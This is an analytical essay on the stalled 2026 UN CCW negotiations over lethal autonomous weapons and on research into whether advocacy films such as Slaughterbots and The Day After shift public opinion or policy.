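Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that the dispute was over the European Union's right to speak. The conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and delegates spent the whole week in informal meetings. The United States proposed five more years of talks, aimed at optional guidelines.

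Halfway through the week, the Campaign announced that 98 states supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The CCW has 128 members, but the 98 may include states outside it, as September's count of 76 did. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, also put the number at around 100.

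*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. During the night, this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without that presumption.

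At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still included a request for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

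The final decision calls for states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. It leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding, and any state can still block it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that, according to a Brazilian diplomat, the states in favour of rules conceded in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

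Tegmark called the result "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years", but officials were more positive. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement", while admitting that the glass might be half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward" in a statement reprinted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

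"Empty" is slightly too harsh, because the 2023 mandate covered only the elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. But the two most important questions, whether states would be bound and what they would have to give up, are as open as before. In 2017, Russell put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even. That forecast looks sound, since the new talks run past the ten-year mark.

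### The opponents' reasons

The main argument against a treaty in the expert talks was that existing law is enough. States that held this view wanted the group to clarify how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, not to write new rules. The United States, for example, accepted that human judgement and control can help an army comply with the law, but denied that the law already requires them. India and Israel worried that a duty of human control might not make clear which stages of a weapon's design and use it covered.

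The ICRC doubts that the weapons could comply with existing law. The Geneva Conventions forbid attacks on soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser, told NPR that a machine may fail to recognise such soldiers.

Critics suspect a simpler motive, that the military powers want to develop the weapons without restrictions. This is compatible with the stated motives, and there is some evidence for it. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the American delegation proposed five years of talks about optional guidelines. Stanciuc reports that, according to EU diplomats who spoke to Politico, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had joined Russia and the United States in resisting binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

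The films do little to rebut the argument that existing law is enough. Murdering senators and students is already a crime everywhere, so a diplomat can find *Slaughterbots* horrifying and still see no need for a new law. Russell would reply that a treaty could restrict the supply of such weapons before anyone uses them to commit murder. His point concerns manufacturing and trade, and neither the laws of war nor a film about victims makes it obvious.

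### Did the films affect the talks?

Any effect would most likely show in the number of states that favour a treaty. By November 2017, 22 states had called for a ban, and by November 2026, 98 had called for a legally binding instrument, which could be weaker. A film seen by millions might have made it easier for an undecided government to support a treaty.

The sequel's timing does not fit well with the steepest rise on record, which came more than four years later, during one week of 2026 when African states joined Brazil's group. Coordination among diplomats explains this rise better than a film does. The Dutch government changed its position on autonomous weapons around the time of the sequel, but Jones mentions this only because a newspaper quoted FLI's Mark Brakel in its coverage, and does not credit the film.

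Several other factors also influenced the talks. The Campaign had been lobbying governments since 2013. The ICRC gave states a detailed proposal in 2021, and its joint appeal with Guterres set a deadline that delegates were still citing in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza then put armed drones in the news every day, so by 2026 delegates did not need a film to imagine them.

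The sequel's demand for a ban on targeting people is easier to trace, and it has not prevailed. The ICRC had proposed the ban before FLI released the sequel, so the film publicised an existing idea. A different approach has made the most progress in Geneva. Bruun and colleagues describe growing support for a two-tier system, which would ban weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate all others. Whether that system would prohibit an accurate drone that hunts people is still in dispute.

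No delegate is known to have said that either film changed a government's position. The only direct reaction on record is the Russian ambassador's complaint about science fiction in 2017, which Russell recounted from memory. FLI expressed only hope of influence. Jones wrote that the sequel's large audience "places the film well to influence United Nations delegates", but offered no later evidence that it had. The diplomats whom reporters quoted in November 2026 talked about binding rules, military powers and slow diplomacy, and none mentioned the films.

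The films may still have helped spread the idea of swarms that target particular groups of people. NPR's preview of the 2026 conference described a swarm that could kill everyone who wears a red sweater, carries a poster or speaks a certain language. This is very close to the first film's scenario and unlike the early campaign's example of a child with a toy gun. But NPR linked the passage to the Campaign's website, so the film's influence on it is a guess.

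Russell made *Slaughterbots* because he thought officials had not understood the danger. The arms-control group Project Ploughshares argues in *The Machines Aren't Waiting* that governments have recognised the risks for years but lack the political will to act on them. The events of 2026 support this. Russia already knew the weapons were possible, and its objection to one verb prevailed over the wishes of 98 states.

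Inside the CCW, public pressure would therefore have to influence Russia and the United States, where it has had the least effect. But Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of its members, 65 or more, can have a negotiating conference convened. By September 2026, 70 members favoured negotiations, so there may already be enough votes, though a state that supports talks in principle may not want to force them on Russia and the United States. The conference might also face the same demand for consensus.

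The alternative is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Rauf told Deen that the most committed governments are increasingly prepared to do this if the talks of 2027 and 2028 fail. The military powers would probably not join such a treaty. The United States never ratified the landmine ban, but over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile. More recently, several European countries have withdrawn from that ban because they feel threatened by Russia.

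## Evidence on whether advocacy films change opinion or policy

No published study appears to have compared the views of people who watched *Slaughterbots* with those of people who did not. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about autonomous weapons, experiments with other fiction, and research on *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war. A film could also affect policy without changing public opinion, by bringing a subject into the news or persuading the few officials who make the decision.

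### Public opinion on autonomous weapons

Most survey respondents opposed autonomous weapons before the film existed. In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 1,000 Americans and reported on the academic blog Duck of Minerva that a majority opposed the weapons and nearly 40% were strongly opposed. Two years later the Open Roboethics Initiative, a Canadian group, ran an online survey in many countries. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, 67% of the survey's respondents wanted an international ban on all types of lethal autonomous weapons.

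*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) cites two polls from after the film's release, both commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In 2018, 61% of people across 28 countries opposed the use of fully autonomous weapons. In 2019, 73% of people in ten EU countries wanted their governments to work towards a ban. The polls put different questions to different people in different countries, so comparing them cannot show whether opinion shifted or what effect the film had. They do suggest that campaigners had plenty of public sympathy, though the American and British governments had opposed a treaty in spite of it.

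Public opinion on autonomous weapons depends on how a survey describes them. In a 2015 American experiment by Horowitz, 41% of respondents supported the weapons when they were described as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives. Support rose to 61% when they were described as more effective and as protecting American soldiers. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only conditions that favour the weapons. She argued that a fair experiment would also have mentioned civilian deaths, malfunctions and a greater likelihood of war, which had worried her own respondents.

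Later researchers tested one of these worries. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large American sample, shows that attitudes depend significantly on whether people think autonomous weapons make more errors than weapons under human control. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The researchers varied what they told respondents about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk affected support in much the same way in all four countries, but the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

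These results suggest that the early campaign's warnings about machines making mistakes may have been more persuasive to the public than *Slaughterbots*, whose drones hit the people they target. But none of these experiments tested Russell's scalability argument, which might move opinion just as much.

### Experiments with fiction

Critics of the campaign suspected that frightening language and films had created the opposition. Carpenter's 2013 survey tested the effect of the wording by asking 500 people about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 about "killer robots". The difference between their answers was within the survey's margin of error.

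Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then tested the effect of films directly, in an experiment they describe in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they would have the films in mind, and the other half answered them afterwards. The experiment also compared the effects of the terms "killer robots" and "autonomous weapons". Neither the order of the questions nor the wording significantly changed views across the whole sample.

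People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and even more so if they were asked about films first. The link with viewing habits is only a correlation, and science fiction fans may differ from other people in many ways. The researchers controlled the order of the questions, so its effect is better evidence that fiction matters, but it appeared only among the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

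This experiment makes it unlikely that Hollywood is responsible for most of the opposition, but it bears only indirectly on *Slaughterbots*. Ticking a film on a list is a much weaker experience than watching one. Most of the films were also entertainment, and the *Terminator* films, for example, do not end by asking the audience to support a treaty. *Slaughterbots* makes a political case throughout, so it could have a larger effect than a reminder of an old film. It could also teach viewers the scalability argument without changing their position on the weapons, which most of them probably opposed already.

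In three experiments, Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, found that dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. They found no evidence for the common belief that such stories reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they can influence it. This is somewhat reassuring for people who make bleak films for political purposes. But willingness to justify violence is very different from support for a treaty, and it doesn't help a campaign that works through the United Nations.

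It is also unclear whether film persuades better than prose. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations*, a preprint of July 2026, compares four ways of presenting a foreign-policy scenario: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated pictures, a long text without pictures, and a short summary. The researchers expected the video to affect people's feelings and policy preferences most. The video did no better than the long text without pictures, and slightly worse than the text with pictures. All three beat the short summary on every measure except attentiveness.

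A professional film might do better than an AI-generated one. Even if it did not, participants in an experiment read what the researchers give them, but few of the millions who watched *Slaughterbots* would have read a long essay about the CCW. On this evidence, the film's main advantage over Russell's articles was probably the size of its audience.

In *I saw it on YouTube*, Kuster studied how 160 people responded to popular online clips of Boston Dynamics robots and a Roomba vacuum cleaner, and found that seeing the advanced robots significantly influenced attitudes to future AI. This is the closest match to how most people saw *Slaughterbots*, but the robots were real and the clips did not argue for a policy.

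### The Day After

*The Day After* is the best-studied precedent. It shows ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a Soviet nuclear attack. According to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), about 100 million people watched the American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983, making it the most-watched television film in history. ABC called it apolitical, but its director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that the network was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar", because Reagan's officials had claimed that Americans could survive a nuclear war.

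*The Day After* did not convert the public to a freeze on nuclear weapons, although activists hoped it would and supporters of nuclear deterrence feared it would. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone before and after the film on the evening of the broadcast. Views on armaments and nuclear war did not change much. Unexpectedly, the film helped Reagan, as people rallied round the president. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll in which support for the freeze movement stayed the same, and another in which more people backed Reagan's nuclear policies after watching.

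Support for a nuclear freeze had little room to grow, because by 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans already favoured one in some polls, although about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour it. Survey data in Powell's University of Chicago thesis show that fear of an imminent nuclear war had peaked in 1982, so it was already falling when the film came out.

Researchers who asked about feelings and intentions found larger changes. For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed the same households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, had less desire to survive one, and were less confident that their own political actions could help prevent one. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they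 had watched the film.

These findings are compatible with the polls, which mostly measured views on government policy. A person can become more worried about nuclear war and still hold the same view of the freeze. But intentions are easier to change than behaviour. Crossen and colleagues also examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and anti-nuclear groups, and found that the film had not mobilised a new movement.

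Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes in people who had not watched *The Day After* as in those who had, and concluded that the publicity and controversy were part of the film's effect. This makes it harder to measure the effect of *Slaughterbots* by comparing viewers with non-viewers, who may have read about it in the news.

*When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert, 1985), a smaller study, had a similar problem. Steyaert gave questionnaires to 63 students before and after they saw the film and to 316 students who had not seen it. Viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, while non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. Steyaert had instead expected viewers to become less inclined to act, because the film would frighten them without offering a clear way to remove the threat. He suggested that discussion of the film had made non-viewers think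 about the subject without the horror. He acknowledged that most comparable studies had not found the same pattern.

Some viewers interpreted the film to fit what they already believed. The *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* followed two families who had campaigned on opposite sides, and neither changed its position. One family called the film propaganda meant to stop Americans from defending themselves, and the other called it a slap in the face for complacent people.

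The film did give activists something to organise around. Freeze groups spent months preparing viewing parties, discussion guides and training for speakers. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programmes and 100 radio programmes around the broadcast, and over 500 people attended a candlelit vigil in Lawrence, Kansas, where much of the film is set. Overpeck concludes that the film motivated popular action because a large movement already existed, but that it did not motivate political change.

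### What the film did to Reagan

The strongest claim for the film *The Day After* is Craig's argument, in *The Day After* (2023), that it contributed to "Reagan's Reversal", the president's turn from confrontation with the Soviet Union towards negotiation. Reagan saw the film at Camp David more than a month before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed".

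Reagan then wrote that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war, a conclusion the freeze movement would have rejected. In his diary on 18 November, two days before the broadcast, he described the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda that his administration would "take over" and present as a reason to continue its existing policy.

Reagan's staff had been working on how to respond to the film. A folder of White House papers, Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *The Day After* (2022), contains a memo of 3 November from Kevin Hopkins, the director of the White House Office of Policy Information. Hopkins expected the film to affect public opinion significantly. He advised supporters of deterrence not to attack its dialogue, its politics or ABC, but to accept that nuclear war would be as horrible as the film showed and then argue about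 how to prevent it. A speech drafted for Reagan pointed out that everything in the film could still happen under a nuclear freeze, and promoted arms reductions and a future missile defence.

Secretary of State George Shultz made a similar case on ABC immediately after the film. Reagan said two days later that people had learned nothing new from it. He went ahead with deploying new missiles in Europe, and more than a year passed before the two superpowers resumed arms talks. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

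The film may have had a delayed effect, but Reagan had other reasons to worry in 1983. In early November the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack. His diary entry of 18 November describes a "most sobering" briefing on America's plans for nuclear war, and a talk with Shultz about opening channels to a Soviet leadership that he thought was "paranoid about being attacked". The record shows that the film affected Reagan emotionally, but not that he would have pursued a different policy without it.

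Hopkins's memo explains why emotional impact may not be enough. Someone who accepts that a film is frightening can still favor a different remedy from the one its makers want. Russell's appeal in the last forty seconds of *Slaughterbots* makes this harder because he says what he wants governments to do, but officials can still ignore it.

### Press coverage and other kinds of film

The effect of *Slaughterbots* on the press is easier to see than any effect on opinion. Even Paul Scharre, its best-known critic, wrote in December 2017 that it had "sparked dozens of news stories", in an article reproduced by CNAS. Digital Trends' *'Slaughterbots' video is a real plea from scientists* counters Ambassador Gill's reassurance that humans were still in charge with Russell's warning that time was running out, which shows how the film gave reporters a vivid reply to the official position.

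*Measurement in AI Policy* suggests that researchers could count terms such as "killer robots" in digital news, but for November 2017 they would have to separate the effect of *Slaughterbots* from that of the Geneva talks.

Campaigners had been using science fiction to attract reporters for years. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events to study how such stories enter global politics. The paper cites a 2014 article from the Campaign's website, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". In the comments on her earlier blog post, Carpenter said campaigners she had talked to chose the phrase "killer robots" mainly to engage the media, and that this seemed to have worked.

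Attention of this kind can narrow a debate. According to *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), most discussion of military AI has concentrated on lethal autonomous weapons. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, add that the public tends to picture vehicles, missiles or drones and overlook cyberattacks. They blame governments, armies and industry for promoting this image, and *Slaughterbots* does nothing to correct it. They also note that military planners use invented scenarios to prepare for future threats, so the officials Russell wanted to reach are familiar with fiction.

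The Campaign took a different approach in 2022 with *Immoral Code*, a 23-minute documentary. Human Rights Watch explains the film's argument that people make decisions according to moral codes shaped by their upbringing, values and beliefs, and that machines cannot. In the film, the international lawyer Thompson Chengeta says that machines can never understand the value of a human life. The proposed remedy is a treaty that would require meaningful human control over weapons and ban those without it.

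A documentary like this is hard to dismiss as science fiction, and its argument does not depend on a forecast about swarms. But it is about three times as long as *Slaughterbots*, and it returns to the kind of moral argument that Russell thought had failed to persuade governments. FLI kept using fiction, releasing *Artificial Escalation* in 2023.

### Panic and credibility

Complaints about panic, like Peter Lee's, predate the film. In 2013 Gregory McNeal, writing in *Forbes*, accused Human Rights Watch of using "scare tactics" on a complex subject. Carpenter replied that the charge makes sense only if the term "killer robots" frightens people more than a neutral description does, and her survey had found that it did not. In her view, campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

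Her survey tested a phrase, and a film that shows students dying might be more frightening. *The Day After* is a better test, because so many experts predicted panic. Some psychiatrists advised people not to watch it alone, and doctors cleared their schedules for the following day. The film did upset people, including a ten-year-old girl who rang a Washington television station, apparently after watching on her own. But the telephone lines set up for distressed viewers received few calls. "We anticipated a panic," one operator said, and described the reaction as thoughtful. Schofield and Pavelchak's households became gloomier and felt less able to help, which is a real harm but falls short of panic.

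The possible damage to scientists' credibility is harder to judge. One reader of Carpenter's post worried that a phrase like "killer robots" would make a serious subject easy to belittle. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test that too, and that the phrase seemed to have little effect in either direction. However, she had measured opinions of the weapons, and the phrase might lower people's opinion of the scientists who warn about them without changing their opinion of the weapons.

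Opponents used the film's fictional form against it, as when the Russian ambassador dismissed it as science fiction, but this does not show that Russell lost standing. Scharre still took his technical claims seriously enough to debate them, and the BBC later chose him for its Reith Lectures. The risk of losing standing is probably greater when campaigners present the fiction as fact, as FLI did in 2021 when it claimed that slaughterbots had already reached the battlefield.
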